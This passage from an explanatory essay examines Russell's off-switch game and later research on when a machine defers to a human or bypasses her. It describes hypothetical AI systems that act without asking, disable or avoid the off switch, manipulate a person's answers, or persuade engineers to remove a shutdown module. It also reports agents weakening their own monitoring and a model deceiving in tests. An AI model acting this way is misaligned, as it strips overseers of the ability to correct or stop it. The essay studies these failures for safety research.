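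Alexander thinks the crux is whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nothing can correct. Russell and Yudkowsky also disagree about how much harm a slightly wrong model would do. In Astral Codex Ten, Russell considers a machine whose final utility function is 0.1 percent off, meaning that people still get at least 99.9 percent of the utility they could have had, which is probably far more than they would achieve unaided. Yudkowsky expects that any learning rule people can now state would produce a utility function so far from human values that maximizing it would destroy everything people care about.

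Russell's 0.1 percent measures the error by the harm it does, so a small error does little harm by definition. But designers set the final utility function only indirectly, by choosing the prior and the model of human behavior. Skalse and Abate's result on discount rates shows that a tiny error in that model can, in the worst case, produce a nearly unrelated reward function. Neither Russell nor Yudkowsky offers evidence in this exchange about how likely that is with a realistic prior.

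### A confident Robbie and an unreliable answer

Neth finds a failure that needs no bug and no vastly intelligent machine, only a confident Robbie and a small chance that Harriet's answer is misleading. Let $G$ be the expected gain from the cases in which an action is good for her, and $L$ the expected loss from the cases in which it is bad, each weighted by its probability. Acting at once is worth $G - L$. If her answer is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, whatever the stakes, deferring is worth $(1-\epsilon)G - \epsilon L$. When Robbie expects the action to be good on balance, it therefore does better by deferring only if

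$$\epsilon < \frac{L}{G+L}$$

This gives the same limits as Wängberg and colleagues' formula, about 31 percent for Russell's hotel, where $G$ is 18 and $L$ is 8, and about 1.2 percent for Neth's, where $G$ is 40.5 and $L$ is 0.5. Harriet determines how often she misleads Robbie, but the amount of error Robbie will tolerate depends only on the prior. The less harm Robbie thinks possible, the less error it takes for Robbie to stop asking.

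Robbie might mishear Harriet, or she might lie, deceive herself or answer strategically. Even if 1.2 percent overestimates the rate of such errors, Neth notes that for any rate above zero, a sufficiently confident Robbie will act without asking. Hearing her answer would not help much if Robbie were free to ignore it. At an error rate of 2 percent, a "no" leaves Robbie about 84 percent sure that she would dislike Neth's hotel. But it expects her to lose only 5 on average if she dislikes the hotel, and to gain 45 if she likes it. It therefore still values the booking at about +2.8 and books despite her answer.

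If the prior is right, it is reasonable for Robbie not to ask. At that error rate, booking at once is worth 40 and deferring is worth 39.68, so Harriet gains 0.32 points on average when Robbie doesn't ask. But suppose the hotel is really worth −30 to her, a value the prior excludes. She then loses 30 if Robbie books at once, but would lose only 0.6 on average if Robbie asked first.

Neth argues that this undermines the purpose of the off-switch game. Its appeal was that designers wouldn't have to specify Harriet's reward function correctly, because Robbie would let her switch it off. Now they have to specify Robbie's prior correctly, which Neth presumes is just as hard. A confident Robbie with the wrong prior could do permanent damage when the decision is as large as turning the sky orange.

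A cautious prior is a partial answer to this, because it may be easier to write than a correct one. In Neth's hotel example, if Robbie gives a 1 percent probability to some disaster worth −1,000 to Harriet, the limit on her error rate rises from about 1.2 percent to about 21 percent. The prior doesn't have to specify what the disaster would be, only that Robbie's plan might cause one. But a prior that is cautious about everything would make Robbie ask about everything, so the designers would have to decide where such caution belongs.

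Neth also questions whether Robbie would value learning. Good's theorem on the value of information assumes that an agent is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. But exact updating is too hard to compute in general, and any physical machine can malfunction, so an intelligent Robbie should give some probability to updating wrongly. In some situations, it would then maximize expected utility by refusing free information. Robbie might also refuse free information if its designers use a decision rule that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. Evidence is sometimes misleading, and such a rule gives that risk more weight, so a machine built to be cautious might avoid finding out what Harriet wants.

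These last points show that exceptions exist, but not how common or harmful they are. If a wrong update could do only limited harm, a tiny chance of one would change Robbie's decision only when the information was worth very little. Neth replies to this kind of objection that a single failure could be irreversible, and that nobody has given a good reason to think failures would be rare. Neth also sees a dilemma for provably beneficial AI in general. Strong assumptions allow interesting proofs but may not hold for real machines, while weak assumptions cover more machines but prove little. Assumptions in between might work, but Neth doubts that anyone knows enough about future AI to say.

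### Making deference a goal

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives Robbie a separate score for each of five goals instead of relying on uncertainty to make it defer. The goals are to defer, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do its task. Robbie gets +1 on deference for proposing an action and waiting, and −1 for acting at once or switching itself off. The task score has an upper and a lower limit, and deference has such a large weight that no gain on the task can make up for failing to defer. This Robbie would ask about Neth's hotel no matter how often Harriet made mistakes, and even if it were certain that she would like the hotel.

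The proof assumes these gaps between the weights and assumes that the machine's scores are accurate, though Nayebi allows for some error if Robbie has learned the scores from data. In a single decision, the probability of a safety failure grows at most in proportion to the errors in Robbie's scores and planning. Russell's steel beam example shows the need for this kind of guarantee, in which a small departure from the assumptions can cause only a small loss. But the theorem uses the largest error in the scores across all possible situations, and data that make Robbie accurate on average don't ensure that this error is small. If the deference score had the wrong sign, like the reward in Carey's game, the error would be too large for the theorem to guarantee anything.

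The version for many decisions is much more restrictive. Its stated conditions can hold only if Robbie values a reward one step away at less than a ninth of the same reward now. The upper limit on the probability of failure then grows more than ninefold with each further step, so it soon stops being informative unless the errors are very small.

Nayebi also proves that a machine can defer perfectly and still do more harm than good. To show that Harriet benefits, Nayebi adds the assumptions that shutdown is not harmful on average and that Harriet presses the switch whenever she should expect shutdown to be better for her than letting Robbie continue. The result then depends less on Robbie's beliefs about her preferences and more on her judgment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not want a self-driving car to obey a toddler riding in it, but a car built on Nayebi's plan, with the toddler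 as its human, would have to wait for the child's approval.

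## The assumption that the situation and the machine fit the model

Even a rational Harriet can judge only what she knows about. In the off-switch game, she knows exactly what the proposed action is worth to her, Robbie knows nothing relevant that she doesn't, and Robbie can learn about her preferences only from her decision. Real situations seldom meet these conditions. The theorem also assumes that Robbie finds the best strategy in the game, which few existing machines try to do.

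### Other ways to learn what Harriet wants

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede in their conclusion that the result depends on Harriet's decision being the only source of information. If Robbie has another source, it may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

Whether Robbie gains by this depends on which source is better. Suppose Robbie could work out the exact value of the first hotel from Harriet's past bookings. Deciding alone would then be worth 18, the same as asking a Harriet who never errs, so Robbie would have no reason to prefer either. But if Harriet is noisily rational with $\beta = 10$, asking is worth only 16.5, and Robbie would gain 1.5 by not asking. The better machines become at predicting people from their records, the more often they will gain by not asking.

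### When Robbie knows things that Harriet doesn't

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, drops the assumption that Harriet knows everything Robbie knows. Each player sees part of the situation. Harriet is perfectly rational, Robbie can ask her without penalty, and both still want the same outcome.

In the paper's main example, Harriet wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. Robbie has code for the job that works on only one of the versions, and only Robbie knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

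| Harriet's system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If Robbie always asks, Harriet has to answer without knowing the type of code. The code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 on average on version 2.0, so she approves. The expected payoff is 1. Her answers are sensible, but she turns down legacy code on version 1.0, which would have been worth 3, because she can't tell it from the modern code that would crash her computer. Robbie can avoid this loss by running legacy code and asking only about modern code. This raises the expected payoff to 1.75, and no other pair of strategies does as well.

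So Robbie may bypass Harriet even though she is rational, its beliefs are correct, and they want the same thing. She is better off on average, but she cannot veto legacy code.

Garber and colleagues prove that Robbie can always defer without loss if Harriet sees everything relevant that Robbie sees, even if neither of them knows the whole situation. The original off-switch game is one such case. If instead Robbie sees everything relevant that Harriet sees, it never needs to defer.

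Most real cases fall in between. Suppose, in the file example, that Harriet sometimes finds out the type of code for herself, and Robbie can't tell whether she has. If she finds out 90 percent of the time, always asking is worth 1.9, which still beats 1.75. Robbie stops asking about legacy code only if she finds out less than 75 percent of the time. A small gap in her knowledge therefore lowers the payoff only slightly and leaves her veto intact, though the 75 percent threshold would change with different payoffs.

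Garber and colleagues show that giving Harriet more information can make Robbie defer to her less. In a variant of the example, her system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. If she sees only the first digit, Robbie always asks. If she sees the full number, she can refuse on 1.0 and approve on 1.1, which is right for one type of code. Those answers are wrong for the other type, which works on 1.0 and fails on 1.1, so Robbie runs that type without asking. The expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but Harriet can no longer veto that type of code. In other games, Robbie defers less when it has less information itself.

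Communication has similar effects. If Robbie can tell Harriet everything it has seen, it can always defer. In the file game, a single word, "legacy" or "modern", would be enough, and the payoff would rise to 2. But when Robbie can send only a limited number of different messages, adding one more can change its behavior from always asking to almost never asking. Limited communication is the realistic case, since a machine that has read thousands of documents can't tell a person everything in them in ten minutes.

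When both players use the best pair of strategies, more information and more communication never lower the expected payoff, even if Robbie defers less. Garber and colleagues argue that a machine that avoids shutdown to maximize a payoff function may still be a concern, because the function may not capture everything Harriet wants. Robbie's prior could also be wrong, which is another reason to want the veto. Garber and colleagues leave open how often games like these arise in practice.

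Playing the best pair of strategies also requires Harriet to draw the right conclusion when Robbie asks her a question. In the file game, a question means that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues consider a Harriet who doesn't draw such conclusions, which they think is closer to how people behave. Giving this Harriet more information can lower the payoff, so Robbie may do better by keeping her less informed.

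### Distorted answers

Robbie might also influence what Harriet says. In an example from *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), Harriet has one of three equally likely preferences, and Robbie can act on any of them. She reports her preference correctly unless Robbie manipulates her first, which makes her name the next option on the list. If Robbie knows that manipulation has this effect, it can work out her true preference from her answer, and the expected utility is more than 2/3. But if Robbie expects this effect and Harriet is in fact immune, it changes an accurate report into a wrong one, and the expected utility is −2/3. Leaving her alone and doing what she says gives an expected utility of 2/3 in both cases.

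If Robbie is confident enough in its beliefs about Harriet, it will manipulate her, so a mistake about one detail of her psychology can turn a good outcome into one worse than shutting down.

Carey and Everitt therefore propose a stricter standard than solving an assistance game. The machine must shut down when told to, make sure that Harriet asks for shutdown whenever she should, and not make itself so indispensable that switching it off does harm. They prove that any machine meeting this standard benefits her on average. But to apply their algorithm directly, designers would need her true utility function, and they acknowledge that designers who had it could instead build a machine to maximize it.

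Robbie could influence more than Harriet's answer. In *Human Compatible*, Russell warns that a proof may assume a program can't rewrite its own code, but the program may persuade people to rewrite it. This is the same kind of failure as the password that leaks through the sound of a keyboard. It would also threaten the separate shutdown module that Carey recommends, because a machine that can't alter the module might persuade engineers to remove it.

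### Solving a large game

The theorems describe the best strategies, but a machine still has to find them. Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with about twenty possible preferences or fewer. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, again including Russell, worked with more than $10^{400}$. In their game, Harriet wants to build a particular house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. Only she can see the plan. She and Robbie both place and break blocks in a space of 1,100 positions, and the pair gains a point for each correct change and loses one for each incorrect change.

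Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard method in which a machine tries out actions and gradually favors those that bring more reward. Most of Robbie's changes early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing and was no help at all. Rewarding it only for the blocks it placed itself helped slightly, but the result was no longer an assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this shortcut could be dangerous, because Robbie might gain by stopping Harriet from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

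In their own method, a neural network uses Harriet's actions to estimate which block belongs in each position and what she will do next. A separate search procedure, adapted from the chess and Go program AlphaZero, uses these estimates to compare possible sequences of moves. With this method, Robbie built 27 percent of the house alongside a simulated Harriet and reduced the number of blocks she had to place or break from 200 to 158.

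To choose a simulated Harriet, Laidlaw and colleagues compared several models with recordings of five people building houses, which directly tested the rationality assumption. The models that maximized reward, including one approximately noisily rational model, predicted people's moves far worse than models trained to imitate the recordings. They were also better at building than real people. After ten minutes alone, the noisily rational model had finished 99 percent of the house, compared with 80 percent for real people. The most accurate imitator had finished only 41 percent, because its small errors added up. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a method called piKL, which searches for good moves but favors those a person would be likely to make. It finished 75 percent and predicted people's moves nearly as well as the imitators did. The sample is tiny, but the results support Russell's view that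 machines need a realistic model of how people act.

They then compared AssistanceZero with two methods modeled on the training of commercial assistants. One predicts what Harriet is about to do and, when confident, does it for her, much as autocomplete does. The other trains that predictor further to imitate an expert human helper. The piKL Harriet needs 245 block changes when working alone. These two methods saved her only four or five of them, while AssistanceZero saved her 66.

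Real people built the same house alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave the imitation-trained assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer block changes with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that when they broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero broke the others. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training chatbots on people's ratings, because it is hard to apply to this game. It is still unknown whether assistance games would beat the full method.

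The experiment shows that a machine can play a large assistance game well enough to help people, which was far from obvious. It is much weaker evidence about the safety theorems, because the game has no off switch and the experimenters made sure most of the assumptions held. They gave each player a definite goal, and they took the test houses from the same collection as the training houses, so Robbie's expectations were roughly right from the start.

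### What a learning machine can guarantee

AssistanceZero comes with no proof that its strategies are close to the best. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, again including Russell, proved a guarantee of this kind for a simpler game that repeats over many rounds. Harriet's preference may change from round to round. In each round she takes an action, and Robbie responds after seeing the action but not the preference. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1.

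The benchmark is the best fixed pair of strategies chosen with hindsight. Over enough rounds, the algorithms are guaranteed to earn about $1 - 1/e$, or 63 percent, as much as that pair. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problems that most experts believe are different turn out to be the same.

The guarantee has demanding conditions:

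- Harriet must follow an algorithm too. In each round, she has to compute a good joint strategy from all her past preferences and play her part in it.
- Robbie must see the reward after every round. Harriet's real satisfaction doesn't come with a number that Robbie can read.
- Her preferences can change, but not in response to what happens in the game. This rules out a Robbie that changes what she wants, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning faces basic limits without this condition.
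- Robbie has no private information, so the guarantee doesn't cover the situations that Garber and colleagues describe.

The guarantee may also take a very long time to become useful. If each player has ten possible actions and the unstated constant in the formula is 1, it rules nothing out for more than the first hundred trillion rounds. This is a worst-case bound, which Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say may be loose, so learning could be much faster. Even then, the guarantee concerns total reward, and one round can lower that total by at most 1. A single terrible decision would hardly affect it, but the off switch is meant to prevent such decisions.

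### The machines that companies build

Developers build language models such as those behind ChatGPT by training a network to predict human-written text and then adjusting it with examples and ratings. They don't write down a prior over Harriet's preferences or design the model to solve an assistance game. Theorem 1 gives no reason to expect deference from a machine that isn't trying to maximize her utility.

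In his 2024 talk, Russell argued that training a network to imitate people gives it the wrong kind of goal. People have goals, so the network is likely to acquire similar ones and pursue them for itself instead of helping people achieve theirs. His example is chatbots that try to persuade users to marry them. In October 2026, ABC News reported that some of OpenAI's agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them. This doesn't test the theorem, because OpenAI did not build the agents to solve assistance games.

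Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at CHAI, pointed out this gap in his 2019 review of *Human Compatible*. He agreed with much of the book, including its move away from fixed objectives. But Russell expected powerful AI to require several conceptual breakthroughs, for instance in understanding language and building up knowledge, while Shah thought it could come from learning alone. In that case, choosing the right objective would not be enough, because a trained network may pursue a different objective from the one its developers trained it on. The most capable systems of 2026 are trained networks, which so far supports Shah's view.

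Russell concedes part of this in the book, where he says that talk of a robot's "purpose" can't yield theorems about real machines. Such a theorem has to refer to something in the machine's design, and "wants to help Harriet" is not a component an engineer can identify.

AssistanceZero comes closer, because part of its network explicitly estimates Harriet's goal. But Laidlaw and colleagues found that after training they could turn off the search and let the network choose moves directly, with no loss of performance. Without the search, AssistanceZero acts much as if it had compared the expected results of its moves, but it no longer does, so a proof about machines that make that comparison wouldn't automatically cover it.

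Laidlaw and colleagues also outline how developers could train a language model on an assistance game. A second language model would play a person with a task in mind, and a third would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The judge would be given the real task, so the assistant would have an incentive to ask questions and less incentive to deceive the person. This would bring the training closer to Russell's model, but the simulated person and the judge would have whatever errors language models have.

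Russell's main reply is that developers should build AI differently, from parts that engineers understand and can analyze as they analyze a nuclear power plant, so that it is safe by construction. He rejects the phrase "making AI safe" because it implies that AI arrives from outside, like an alien spaceship, and that people must then tame it. He also suggests "formal oracles", which only choose the next valid step in a mathematical argument. Such an oracle needs no model of Harriet's preferences because it never acts on them. Computers could also block any software that lacks a proof that it meets stated safety conditions.

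Russell has kept to this position. InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on his comments in The Guardian, says that he objected to a proposal by Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, to slow AI development to give safety research more time. Russell wants developers to show that a system is safe before they release it, as aircraft makers must, even if that takes more than a year.

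The following month, OpenAI's decision to scrap a model that had behaved deceptively in tests prompted an interview with him, The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he said that people imagine the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want, and that this is unattainable. His view is consistent with assistance games, in which Robbie is useful without ever being certain what Harriet wants.

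As an answer to Shah, though, this supports changing the technology but doesn't show that the theorems apply to the technology in use. It also depends on whether machines built from well-understood parts can match trained networks, and Russell has not shown that they can. Certification would be demanding even for his own approach, because a developer relying on Theorem 1 would first have to show that the machine meets the theorem's assumptions.
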